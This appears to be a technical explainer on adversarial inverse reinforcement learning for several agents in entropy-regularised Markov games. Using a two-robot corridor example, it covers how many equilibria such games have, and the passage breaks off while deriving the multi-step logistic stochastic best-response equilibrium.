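# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for several agents in entropy-regularised Markov games

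## What is being inferred, and why does the likelihood need one behaviour for each set of rewards?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing this function by hand is difficult even for small tasks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the example of putting a peg into a hole using camera images, which already requires a non-trivial reward. People can often do tasks for which they could not write a reward function, and IRL learns from recordings of them doing those tasks.

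Multi-agent IRL extends the problem to agents that affect one another, such as drivers at a junction or a few large traders in a thin market. It aims to recover each agent's reward function from a record of what they all did. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an algorithm called MA-AIRL to do this in large or continuous environments whose rules the learner does not know. MA-AIRL builds on methods that treat the inference as statistical estimation and choose the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most probable. These methods need a likelihood, p(data | rewards), which exists only if each candidate set of rewards determines how the agents would behave. There is a standard way to ensure this for a single agent, but there was none for several agents, because the same rewards can support several stable patterns of behaviour.

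### Markov games and demonstrations

In a Markov game, N agents act simultaneously in each state. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) that gives the probability of the next state, a distribution for the first state, and a reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) for each agent i, which may depend on every agent's actions. Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) gives the probability of each of its actions in state s. Each agent aims for a high expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

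Two delivery robots keep meeting in a narrow corridor. At each meeting, they choose simultaneously whether to keep to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each receives 1. Otherwise, they block each other and each receives 0. This game has a single state, so nothing carries over from one meeting to the next. A fuller version would include the robots' positions in the state, and a blocked corridor would change where they stand at the next step.

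Demonstrations are recorded sequences of states and joint actions, here a log such as "both left, both left, left and right, both left". The log does not include the rewards. In the setting of Yu and colleagues, the learner has only this log as evidence and cannot ask the experts for more.

Deriving behaviour from rewards requires a solution concept, a rule for what rational agents do. The most familiar is the Nash equilibrium, a set of independent policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. For example, it is a Nash equilibrium for both robots always to keep left, because neither gains by switching to the right alone.

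### Maximum-entropy inference for one agent

Suppose the second robot is programmed to always keep left. It is then part of the first robot's environment, and the first robot faces a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker. The unknown is θ, the reward for passing.

Perfect rationality is a poor model for estimating θ. Every positive θ makes "always left" the optimal policy, so θ = 0.1 and θ = 100 predict the same behaviour. When θ is zero, all policies are optimal, so the model doesn't predict which one the agent will follow. If the log contains even one "right", that action has probability zero under every positive θ.

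In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced strict optimality with a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. Following the principle of maximum entropy, they chose the most uncertain distribution that agrees with certain statistics of the data. Ziebart later refined this to maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent could have seen by then. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum entropy principle to games in which each agent responds to the aggregate behaviour of a very large population.

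Gleave and Toyer derive the resulting policy as the solution of a constrained optimisation. They maximise causal entropy subject to the condition that the policy's expected feature totals equal the demonstrator's, where features are measured quantities such as the number of successful passes. The multipliers on that condition turn out to act as the weights of a reward. The policy itself comes from a recursion that starts at the last step, T, and works backwards:

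- At the last step, the value of an action is its reward: Q_T(s, a) = r(s, a).
- The value of a state is a soft maximum over actions: Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a).
- The policy is a softmax: πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)).
- One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the expected value of the next state: Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)].

Better actions are exponentially more probable, but every action has some probability, so the model allows for mistakes. The rationality parameter λ multiplies the reward inside the softmax, and these formulas set it to 1. At λ = 0 the agent plays at random, and at large λ it plays almost optimally. Doubling λ while halving the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so Yu and colleagues can fix λ at 1 without losing generality.

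The recursion leaves nothing to choose. The reward fixes Q at the last step, Q fixes V and the policy there, and these fix Q one step earlier. Two equally good actions get equal probability, whereas under strict optimality any mixture of the two would do. In terms of optimisation, the expected reward at a step is linear in the action probabilities and entropy is strictly concave, so their sum has exactly one maximiser. Each reward therefore yields exactly one policy. (The reverse fails: many rewards can yield the same policy.)

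With one policy per reward, the probability of a trajectory τ is the product of the probability of its first state, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities. If every action leads to one certain next state and there is no discounting, the V terms cancel from each step to the next and only the first remains:

p(τ) = exp(r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)) / Z, with Z = exp V₁(s₁).

The log-likelihood of one demonstration is its total reward minus log Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of exponentiated total reward over all possible trajectories. Raising the reward of the observed actions increases the first term, but it also increases Z, and does so more when those actions are already probable under the model. The gradient with respect to the reward parameters is therefore the average gradient of total reward along the demonstrations minus its average along trajectories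 from the model's current policy, and learning stops when the two averages are equal.

In the corridor, suppose the first robot passes its programmed partner by keeping left in 8 of 10 meetings. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and summing over them gives Z = (1 + e^θ)¹⁰. The log-likelihood is therefore 8θ − 10 log(1 + e^θ). Its gradient, 8 − 10 e^θ/(1 + e^θ), is the observed number of passes minus the expected number. At θ = 0 the expected number is 5, so gradient ascent increases θ until the expected number reaches 8, at θ = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

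Yu and colleagues, like much of the literature, write the probability of a trajectory as proportional to exp(total reward) times the transition probabilities. This is exact when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random it describes an agent that acts as if it could choose their outcomes. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to the backward step, which becomes Q = r + log E[exp V(s′)] instead of r + E[V(s′)]. If a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth −10 otherwise, its expected value is −8, but the first formula gives about 7.7, so an agent using it would prefer the gamble to a safe option worth 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artefact of exact inference in the model. The causal version avoids it by using the plain expectation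 in the backward step. Its log-likelihood, averaged over many demonstrations, is still the expected total reward minus V₁(s₁) plus a constant, so V₁(s₁) still takes the place of log Z.

The main practical difficulty is computing Z. The recursion avoids enumerating trajectories, but it requires known transition rules and a state space small enough to sweep. The adversarial methods that MA-AIRL builds on replace this computation with sampling.

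### What breaks with several agents

If the second robot now chooses for itself, the recursion cannot get past its first step. The first robot's reward for "left" depends on what the second does, so the value of "left" depends on the second robot's policy, which in turn depends on the first's. One has to solve for both policies together, and there may be more than one solution.

The corridor game has three Nash equilibria. Both robots may always keep left, both may always keep right, or each may toss a fair coin. (Against a coin-tosser, left and right are equally good, so tossing a coin is a best reply.) The likelihood of a log of play then has two parts:

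p(data | rewards) = Σₑ p(data | equilibrium e) × p(equilibrium e | rewards).

The first factor is unproblematic. The second is a rule for selecting among equilibria, which the rewards do not determine. They are symmetric between left and right, so they cannot explain why a particular pair of robots settled on the left. Bergerson's (2021) review of the field, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists as a practical limitation of the Nash equilibrium that several outcomes can have equal value, with no mechanism for choosing one.

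The missing factor changes which rewards the data favour. Suppose the log shows ten meetings and both robots keep left every time. The keep-left reward gives each robot 1 for going left, whatever the other does. Its only equilibrium is "both left", so the log has probability 1. Under the matching reward, the log's probability depends on the rule for selecting an equilibrium.

| Rule for selecting an equilibrium of the matching game | Probability of ten "both left" meetings |
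|---|---|
| Always "both left" | 1 |
| Always "both right" | 0 |
| Draw one of the three at random, once for the whole log | about 1/3 |
| Draw one of the three at random afresh at each meeting | about 1/6,300 |

Depending on the rule, the same ten observations leave the two rewards tied, favour the keep-left reward by a factor of three or of thousands, or rule out the matching reward. More data of the same kind does not help under the third rule, where the ratio is still one to three after a thousand identical meetings.

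Nash equilibrium has another defect as the basis of a likelihood, which strict optimality shares. If just one of the ten meetings goes wrong, with one robot on each side, "both left" and "both right" give the whole log a probability of zero, and so does the keep-left reward. Only coin-tossing gives it a nonzero probability, although the other nine meetings looked nothing like coin-tossing. Yu and colleagues object that Nash equilibrium assumes agents never take a suboptimal action, while real demonstrators do.

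Giving each robot a softmax response removes the zero probabilities. Each robot then has exactly one response to any given policy of the other, and a pair of policies that are softmax responses to each other is a quantal response equilibrium. However, each robot's policy still depends on the other's. Yu and colleagues point out that all these concepts define joint behaviour only implicitly, through constraints that must hold simultaneously, and give no explicit distribution whose likelihood one could maximise.

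### How earlier methods coped

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) assume the ambiguity away for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The equilibria of these games are minimax policies, in which each player guards against the worst the other can do. All equilibria give the same value, so the ambiguity is at its mildest here. They first assume that players pick uniformly among the K(r) minimax policies for reward r, so that each has probability 1/K(r). This treats the policies as countable, but the minimax strategies of a zero-sum game form a convex set, so if there are two there is a continuum. They then assume that the equilibrium is unique for every reward of interest, and the likelihood becomes 1 if the observed policies are minimax under r and 0 if not. They also assume that the observer knows both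 players' complete policies, not just a sample of their actions.

A likelihood of this kind can only exclude rewards. It is the same for all those that remain, so the prior distribution determines which one becomes the estimate. Lin and colleagues derive linear inequalities that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies, so a prior centred on zero would return zero. Their experiment shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. They simulated a football game with 800 states on a 4 × 5 grid and tried to recover each player's chance of scoring from each square. The root-mean-square error was 0.45 with the least informative prior and 0.026 with the most informative. They then had an agent play using the recovered rewards, under altered rules for how players lose the ball. With the least informative prior, it won none of the decided games, while random play won about a fifth. With either of the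 two most informative priors, it did about as well as with the true rewards.

The 2014 paper acknowledges that, for games that are not zero-sum, a likelihood requires an assumed mechanism for selecting an equilibrium, and that the choice of mechanism will affect the rewards recovered. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) fixes the type of equilibrium in advance. It treats five types, including the coordination equilibrium, in which every player gets the most that any joint action could give it, and the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The players must agree on the type, and the observer must know both the type and the policies.

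This works where payoffs rank the equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, but only the first is a coordination equilibrium. The labels do not help in the corridor. "Both left" and "both right" each give both robots the maximum of 1, so both are coordination equilibria and both have the highest total payoff. Only the payoff is unique in this game, although Lin and colleagues state that coordination equilibria are unique where they exist. Their likelihood for coordination equilibria would assign probability 1 to each of the two patterns, so the probabilities would sum to 2 instead of 1.

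*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) instead uses maximum entropy to select a single behaviour. It works with correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no player, told only its own action, gains by deviating. The amount a player could gain by deviating is its regret. Among all joint distributions whose regret is no higher than that of the demonstrations, whatever the true utility weights are, the method picks the one with the highest entropy. These distributions form a convex set, so the choice is unique, and the chosen distribution minimises the worst-case prediction loss over that set.

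The assumptions are again substantial. The games are one-shot matrix games with no changing state, utility is a linear function of known features with weights common to all players, and players care about low regret but not about which correlated equilibrium they end up in. The last assumption leads to odd predictions in the corridor. Suppose the robots keep left at every meeting and "passed" is the only feature. The uniform distribution over all four joint actions has zero regret, so it satisfies the constraints, and no distribution has higher entropy. The method therefore predicts that the robots will block each other half the time. Waugh and colleagues offer an extra constraint that preserves the players' observed utilities. With it, the method predicts "both left" half the time and "both right" the other half, even though the robots were never seen keeping right. A stricter version, which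 matches the regret of each possible deviation separately, recovers "both left".

Their method is also mainly for prediction. The fitted model has a separate vector of utility weights for each possible deviation, and these need not combine into one reward function that a designer could reuse. The abstract of an earlier version, by Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), listed recovering a reward function among the paper's aims, but the 2013 abstract omits it.

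## Does entropy regularisation give a game a single equilibrium?

A game can have several equilibria even with an entropy bonus. The bonus gives a single agent exactly one optimal policy, and it gives an agent in a game exactly one best response to any fixed policies of the others. But in a game the others' policies are not fixed, because they are also responses, so more than one combination of policies can be an equilibrium. The corridor game, for example, has three equilibria once the robots are rational enough. Two-player zero-sum games have only one, provided the bonus enters the players' objectives in the right way.

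### Quantal response equilibrium

In an entropy-regularised Markov game, each agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. In each state s the bonus is H(πᵢ)/λ, where H(πᵢ) = −Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the entropy of the agent's policy there. Given everyone's policies, three quantities describe agent i's prospects:

- The value of a joint action a is Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′), summed over next states.
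- The expected return of the agent's own action, qᵢ(s, aᵢ), is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the other agents' actions, weighted by their policies.
- The value of a state is Vᵢ(s) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + H(πᵢ)/λ, summed over the agent's own actions.

The agent's best response is the softmax πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(λ qᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ qᵢ(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all its actions a′. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of independent policies that satisfies this equation for every agent, state and action. It is a fixed point, so if every agent plays its best response to the current policies, no policy changes.

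In the corridor, suppose that λ = 4 and the second robot keeps left with probability 0.9. The first robot expects a reward of 0.9 from keeping left and 0.1 from keeping right, so it keeps left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.961. The second robot responds by keeping left with probability of about 0.976. If they continue responding to each other, both probabilities converge to 0.979, which is a QRE.

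McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), where they proved that such an equilibrium exists and fitted the model to experimental data by maximum likelihood. In 1998 they extended it to extensive-form games, in which players may move one after another. Existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem because softmax responses vary continuously with the policies, but the theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

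Definitions for Markov games differ in whether agents also care about their future entropy bonuses. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include these bonuses in the value function, as above. Yu and colleagues' version of the QRE counts only future rewards, as does the model in *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents* (2020). Etesami and Straehle object there that a soft maximum overstates the value of a state with many similar actions. If n actions are all worth z, the maximum is z, but the soft maximum is z + (log n)/λ. The choice of definition can change the number of equilibria in a Markov game, though it makes no difference in a one-shot game.

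### Why zero-sum games have only one

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, write the regularised one-shot version of a two-player zero-sum game as a single objective, which player 1 maximises through its policy μ and player 2 minimises through its policy ν:

F(μ, ν) = μᵀAν + H(μ)/λ − H(ν)/λ.

Here A is the matrix of payoffs to player 1, so μᵀAν is player 1's expected payoff. Subtracting player 2's bonus does not affect player 1's choice, because player 1 cannot influence that bonus in a one-shot game. The same holds with the players reversed, so the QREs of the game are exactly the saddle points of F. Since entropy is strictly concave, F is strictly concave in μ and strictly convex in ν.

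Suppose that (μ₁, ν₁) and (μ₂, ν₂) were both QREs. Each policy is a best response to its partner, which gives a chain of inequalities:

F(μ₂, ν₁) ≤ F(μ₁, ν₁) ≤ F(μ₁, ν₂) ≤ F(μ₂, ν₂) ≤ F(μ₂, ν₁).

The first and last terms of the chain are the same, so all its terms are equal. Then μ₁ and μ₂ both maximise F against ν₁. A strictly concave function has only one maximiser, so μ₁ = μ₂. The same argument for player 2 gives ν₁ = ν₂.

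Backward induction extends this result to Markov games with a finite horizon. At the last step, each state is a one-shot zero-sum game with a single QRE and therefore a single value. One step earlier, the payoff of each joint action is its reward plus the expected value of the next state. Each state at that step is therefore also a one-shot zero-sum game with a single QRE, and the same argument applies to each earlier step.

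With an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from, but discounting still makes the solution unique. Any guess at the value of each state implies a one-shot game in each state, and the values of those games become the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the payoffs they imply differ by at most γd, and so do the values of the one-shot games. Each round therefore shrinks the difference by the factor γ, so only one set of values can stay unchanged from one round to the next. Those values determine the one-shot game in each state, and therefore the stationary policies.

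Both arguments require the later values to stay zero-sum. They stay zero-sum if each player's objective subtracts the opponent's bonus at every step, as F does, or ignores future bonuses. They may not be zero-sum if each player counts only its own future bonuses, because both players then gain from reaching a state where they can randomise more.

Even a game with no rewards can have several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose left or right. If they choose the same side, they move to a second state where each has 55 interchangeable actions. Otherwise the game ends. Every reward is zero, but without discounting the second state is worth (log 55)/λ ≈ 4/λ to each player in entropy bonuses. The first choice is therefore the corridor game with a payoff of 4/λ for matching. The softmax multiplies this payoff by λ, so for any λ the players behave like the robots at λ = 4 and have three equilibria.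 Eight actions each in the second state would be enough to produce three equilibria.

### Three equilibria in the corridor

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second robots keep left. Left has an expected return of q and right has 1 − q, so the first robot's response is p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2q − 1))), and the second robot's response to p has the same form. Both responses increase with the other's probability. If p were larger than q, the second robot's response to p would be larger than the first robot's response to q, which would make q larger than p. Every QRE is therefore symmetric, and a single equation describes them all:

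p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))).

p = 0.5 is always a solution. The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in p, steepest at p = 0.5, where its slope is λ/2. It crosses the diagonal only once for λ up to 2, but for larger λ it is steeper than the diagonal at p = 0.5 and must cross it twice more, giving three solutions.

| λ | Probability of keeping left in each QRE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.5, 0.929 |
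| 4 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 |

So the likelihood is still undefined where the robots are at all good at passing each other. At λ = 4, ten "both left" meetings have a probability of about 0.65 under the highest solution, about one in a million under coin-tossing, and less than 10⁻³³ under the lowest. A rival reward, which pays 1 for going left whatever the other robot does, has a single QRE, under which the same ten meetings have a probability of about 0.70. The data barely separate the two rewards if one assumes the highest solution for the matching game, but favour the keep-left reward by a factor of roughly 700,000 if one assumes coin-tossing.

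The game can have several QREs even without symmetry between left and right. If passing on the right pays 1.1 instead of 1, there are still three QREs at λ = 4, in which the probability of keeping right is about 0.021, 0.454 and 0.986.

McKelvey and Palfrey show that, in generic games, the logit form selects a unique Nash equilibrium in the limit as λ grows. At λ = 0 every game has one QRE, uniform random play, and one can follow it continuously as λ increases. In the altered corridor, this path leads to "both right". Following the path gives a rule for choosing an equilibrium, but the other QREs still exist, and a pair of robots that had settled on the left would be at one the rule does not choose. Someone who applied the rule to the robots' log would tend to conclude, falsely, that passing on the left gives a higher reward. In the exactly symmetric corridor, the path forks at λ = 2.

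Noise can even add equilibria to a game that has only one Nash equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always better and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. For example, let both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0.99. At λ = 20 there is a symmetric QRE in which each player cooperates about 10% of the time, and another QRE in which one cooperates about 45% of the time and the other almost never. Cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by only 0.01, so the first player in the second QRE is close to indifferent. The other player gains much more by defecting, because the first often cooperates.

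### Conditions that guarantee uniqueness

One identity yields the main sufficient conditions for one-shot games. Suppose that x and p are two QREs of the same game. In each of them, the log-probability of an action is λ times its expected return plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other, multiplying by the change in the action's probability and summing over agent i's actions gives

Σ (xᵢ(a) − pᵢ(a)) (log xᵢ(a) − log pᵢ(a)) = λ Σ (xᵢ(a) − pᵢ(a)) (qᵢ(a; x) − qᵢ(a; p)),

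where qᵢ(a; x) is the expected return of action a when the others play x. The constants drop out because the changes in probability sum to zero. The left side is positive unless xᵢ = pᵢ, since the logarithm is increasing. So if the right side, added up over all agents, can never be positive, the game cannot have two QREs.

Games with this property are called monotone. Roughly, when all agents in a monotone game shift their policies together, the actions they shift towards do not become more attractive on balance. The corridor game is not monotone, because if both robots shift towards the left, left becomes better for both.

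The sum is exactly zero in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can be positive with more players. For example, the corridor becomes a zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the robots' total, but the robots still have three QREs at λ = 4. The sum is zero if the agents of a zero-sum game interact only in pairs. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, use a weighted form of this to prove that every weighted zero-sum polymatrix game has exactly one QRE, even if each agent has its own λ. In such a game, each agent plays two-player games with its neighbours in a network, using the same action in all of them, and some positive weighting of the agents' payoffs always sums to zero. They also prove that the continuous-time form of softmax Q-learning, in which agents gradually update their estimates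 of each action's payoff, converges to this QRE exponentially fast. As the agents learn, a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the QRE and their current policies always decreases, and the term that could have increased it is the sum that is zero here.

The result is not trivial, because zero-sum networks can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a game with infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which seven agents formed a chain and each was rewarded for matching the next agent and mismatching the previous one. Without exploration, the odd-numbered agents always settled on the same action, but the even-numbered ones ended with a different mix of actions in each of 100 runs. When all seven explored, every run reached the same QRE. When only the first three explored, agents 4 and 6 still failed to settle on a unique outcome, so exploration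 by only some of the agents does not always select a single equilibrium.

Small λ also guarantees uniqueness, whatever the payoffs look like. Let Δ be the largest difference between any two payoffs that one agent can receive, and let tᵢ be half the summed absolute change in agent i's action probabilities between the two QREs. The left side of the identity is at least 4tᵢ², by Pinsker's inequality. The right side is at most 2λΔ tᵢ times the sum of the other agents' t. Adding up over N agents gives

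4 Σ tᵢ² ≤ 2λΔ(N − 1) Σ tᵢ².

If λΔ(N − 1) < 2, this is possible only when every tᵢ is zero, so there is a single QRE. For the two robots, Δ = 1, so the condition is λ < 2. The corridor's extra equilibria begin at λ = 2, so no weaker condition on λΔ alone could cover all two-player games.

Etesami and Straehle use a contraction argument to prove that an infinite-horizon Markov game has a single equilibrium when no reward exceeds (1 − γ)²/(2γNλ) in absolute value. In their model, an agent's reward depends on the joint state and its own action, so agents affect one another only through the states they reach. The condition is very strict. With two agents, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, λ must be below about 0.0028. At that limit, an agent would choose the better of two actions only about 51.4% of the time, even if the gap between them were as large as these rewards allow.

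Etesami and Straehle call the assumption unrestrictive because one can scale the rewards down, although they add that this may not suit every case. But with λ fixed, scaling the rewards down makes the agents play more randomly, and the resulting game is a different one, whose equilibrium is unique because the agents barely respond to anything. Their condition for a finite horizon is milder but still stricter than necessary. If the corridor is written as one choice followed by a final reward of 1 or 0, this condition guarantees uniqueness up to λ = 0.25, but uniqueness holds up to λ = 2.

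### The claim for general-sum games

Freihaut and Ramponi state in the February 2025 version of their paper that entropy regularisation ensures a unique equilibrium, and they apply this to general-sum Markov games. The setting has finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. Their analysis of the QRE specialises to two players, and one of its theorems also assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability. They place no limit on λ relative to the payoffs, and the uniqueness claim does not require the game to be zero-sum or monotone. (They do assume a zero-sum game later, for a different result about identifying rewards.)

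The claim is false as stated, because none of this excludes the corridor, which has three QREs at λ = 4. All three give every action a probability of at least 0.02. The corridor also belongs to the family of coordination games that the paper uses as its running example. In these games, both players get A if they both choose the first action and D if they both choose the second, and they get B or C if their choices differ, where D > B and A > C. The corridor is the case A = D = 1 and B = C = 0.

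The paper cites Leonardos and colleagues for the claim, whose uniqueness theorem covers only one-shot, weighted zero-sum network games. Their theorem that a QRE exists holds for arbitrary games, but it does not limit the number of equilibria.

The numerical example in Freihaut and Ramponi has a single QRE, but only because its players are noisy. The example is a stag hunt in which each player gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing otherwise. The players hunt stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89, which correspond to λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 respectively. The paper's formulas use λ for the temperature, but the reported probabilities fit only if these numbers multiply the reward. The same game has three QREs if both players have the same λ and it exceeds about 3.6. At λ = 4, the probability of hunting stag in these equilibria is about 0.03, about 0.13 and nearly 1.

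The error affects the step from a reward to a prediction, which is needed for a likelihood. One can still check whether given policies form a QRE under a given reward by substituting them into the softmax equations.

### Using entropy to choose among correlated equilibria

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, assume perfectly rational agents and use entropy to choose among their equilibria instead of as a bonus. These are correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal. In a one-shot game, the conditions for equilibrium are linear in the joint probabilities, so exactly one equilibrium has the highest entropy.

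In a Markov game the gain from deviating also depends on future play, so the equilibrium constraints contain products of unknown probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues show that treating whole sequences of actions as the variables makes the problem convex again, but the size of the problem then grows exponentially with the horizon. They therefore work backwards from the last step, where they find the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium in each state. At each earlier step they maximise the entropy of the current joint action plus the expected entropy of later ones, and the equilibrium conditions include the expected returns from later play. The agents must be in equilibrium even in states that they never reach. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) presents this method and the single-agent one as applications of the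 same principle.

Other ways of choosing a correlated equilibrium make assumptions about the agents' preferences, for instance that they pick the one with the highest total payoff. For an observer who knows only that the agents are in some correlated equilibrium, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the worst-case log-loss (the average negative log-probability of what the agents actually do). Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken. Two drivers get 0 each if both stay on course and 3 each if both swerve, and if only one stays, that driver gets 4 and the other 1. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. Among the four equilibria they compare, it is the only one that gives a crash a positive probability. By contrast, Chicken has three QREs at λ = 4 with softmax responses, as the corridor does, because the two games have the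 same payoff differences once one player's actions are relabelled.

This gives one prediction for each set of rewards, but it limits what can be inferred about them. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the correlated equilibria unchanged, so the size of the rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour. In the corridor, it gives the same uniform prediction as the basic method of Waugh and colleagues, however much the robots gain by passing. Because it assumes perfect rationality, it also gives mistakes zero probability again. The logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium of Yu and colleagues keeps the softmax and obtains a single joint distribution by having the agents re-draw their actions in turn.

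## How does the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium define one joint policy and a usable likelihood?

The logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium (LSBRE) is the long-run distribution of joint actions when agents take turns re-drawing their actions. Each agent draws from a softmax of its payoffs given the others' current actions. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent responds to the others' policies. Responding to actual actions makes the joint distribution unique, however rational the agents are. The distribution is still hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues replace its likelihood with a product of the agents' conditional probabilities. This replacement is valid only if the agents' incentives are compatible in a particular way, which they are not in a game such as matching pennies.

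### One-shot games

The procedure starts from any joint action. Agent 1 re-draws its action, then agent 2, and so on in a fixed order, and after agent N a new round begins. On its turn, agent i chooses action aᵢ with probability

Pᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = exp(λ rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' current actions and the sum runs over all of agent i's own actions a′. The joint action after each round depends only on the one before it, so the rounds form a Markov chain. Yu and colleagues define the LSBRE as the chain's stationary distribution, which is the distribution that another round leaves unchanged.

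In the corridor at λ = 4, a robot that re-draws its action while its partner holds left will choose left with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.982. The same holds for right, so the robots match with probability 0.982 after any re-draw. By symmetry, the LSBRE gives "both left" and "both right" a probability of 0.491 each, and each of the two ways of blocking a probability of 0.009. Each robot keeps left half the time, but their choices are strongly correlated.

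Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013), in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, prove that a chain of this kind has exactly one stationary distribution. A softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a round can end in any joint action, wherever it started. If two copies of the chain start from different points, each round has at least some fixed probability ε of ending with both on the same joint action. From then on they can use the same random draws and stay together. The probability that they are still apart after k rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, so both copies approach the same distribution.

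The proof works for any λ, whereas the corridor has three QREs once λ exceeds 2. A stationary distribution satisfies π(b) = Σ π(a) M(a, b), where M(a, b) is the probability that a round starting at joint action a ends at b. This equation is linear in π because the rewards fix M. The QRE equations are nonlinear because each agent's policy appears inside the exponentials that determine the other agents' policies, so they can have several solutions.

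The idea predates its use in inverse reinforcement learning. The chain goes back to Blume's log-linear learning (1993), according to *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011). Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) proposed its stationary distribution as a solution concept for one-shot games in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*. In their version, a randomly chosen agent re-draws at each step. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls this distribution the "logit equilibrium", which is easy to confuse with the logit form of the QRE. Yu and colleagues extended the idea to Markov games and used it for inference.

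### What the joint policy assumes about the agents

Two robots that choose independently could not produce the corridor's LSBRE. If each kept left half the time, they would block each other at half of their meetings. To match 98% of the time while using both sides equally, they need something that links their choices, such as a shared signal or a negotiation before they move. Yu and colleagues allow for policies that "require additional coordination signals".

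The turn-taking can model such a negotiation, but the negotiation may have to be long. At λ = 4, the robots' shared side changes on average about once in 28 rounds, and at λ = 10 about once in 11,000. After only a few rounds, the result would depend mostly on where the robots started, which the rewards do not determine. Auletta and colleagues wanted a solution concept that agents reach quickly from any starting point. They found that the time needed grows exponentially with λ in two-player coordination games, but in some other games it stays below a bound that does not depend on λ.

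LSBRE gives the log of ten "both left" meetings a definite probability under each reward. At λ = 4, each such meeting has a probability of 0.491 under the matching reward, so ten in a row have a probability of about 0.0008. Under the keep-left reward, the same log has a probability of about 0.70, making it about 850 times as likely as under the matching reward.

This factor is so large because LSBRE treats each meeting as a fresh draw from the joint policy. Robots with the matching reward should pass on the right about half the time, even if they have just passed on the left. LSBRE removes the ambiguity by giving both conventions a share of the probability, so it cannot describe a pair of robots that has settled on one side. A pair that has settled on the left would look to an observer using LSBRE like robots that prefer the left.

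### Games with several time steps

For Markov games, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last time step and use the turn-taking chain to find the joint policy in each state. With λ = 1 and no discounting, as in their derivation, a consistent recursion is:

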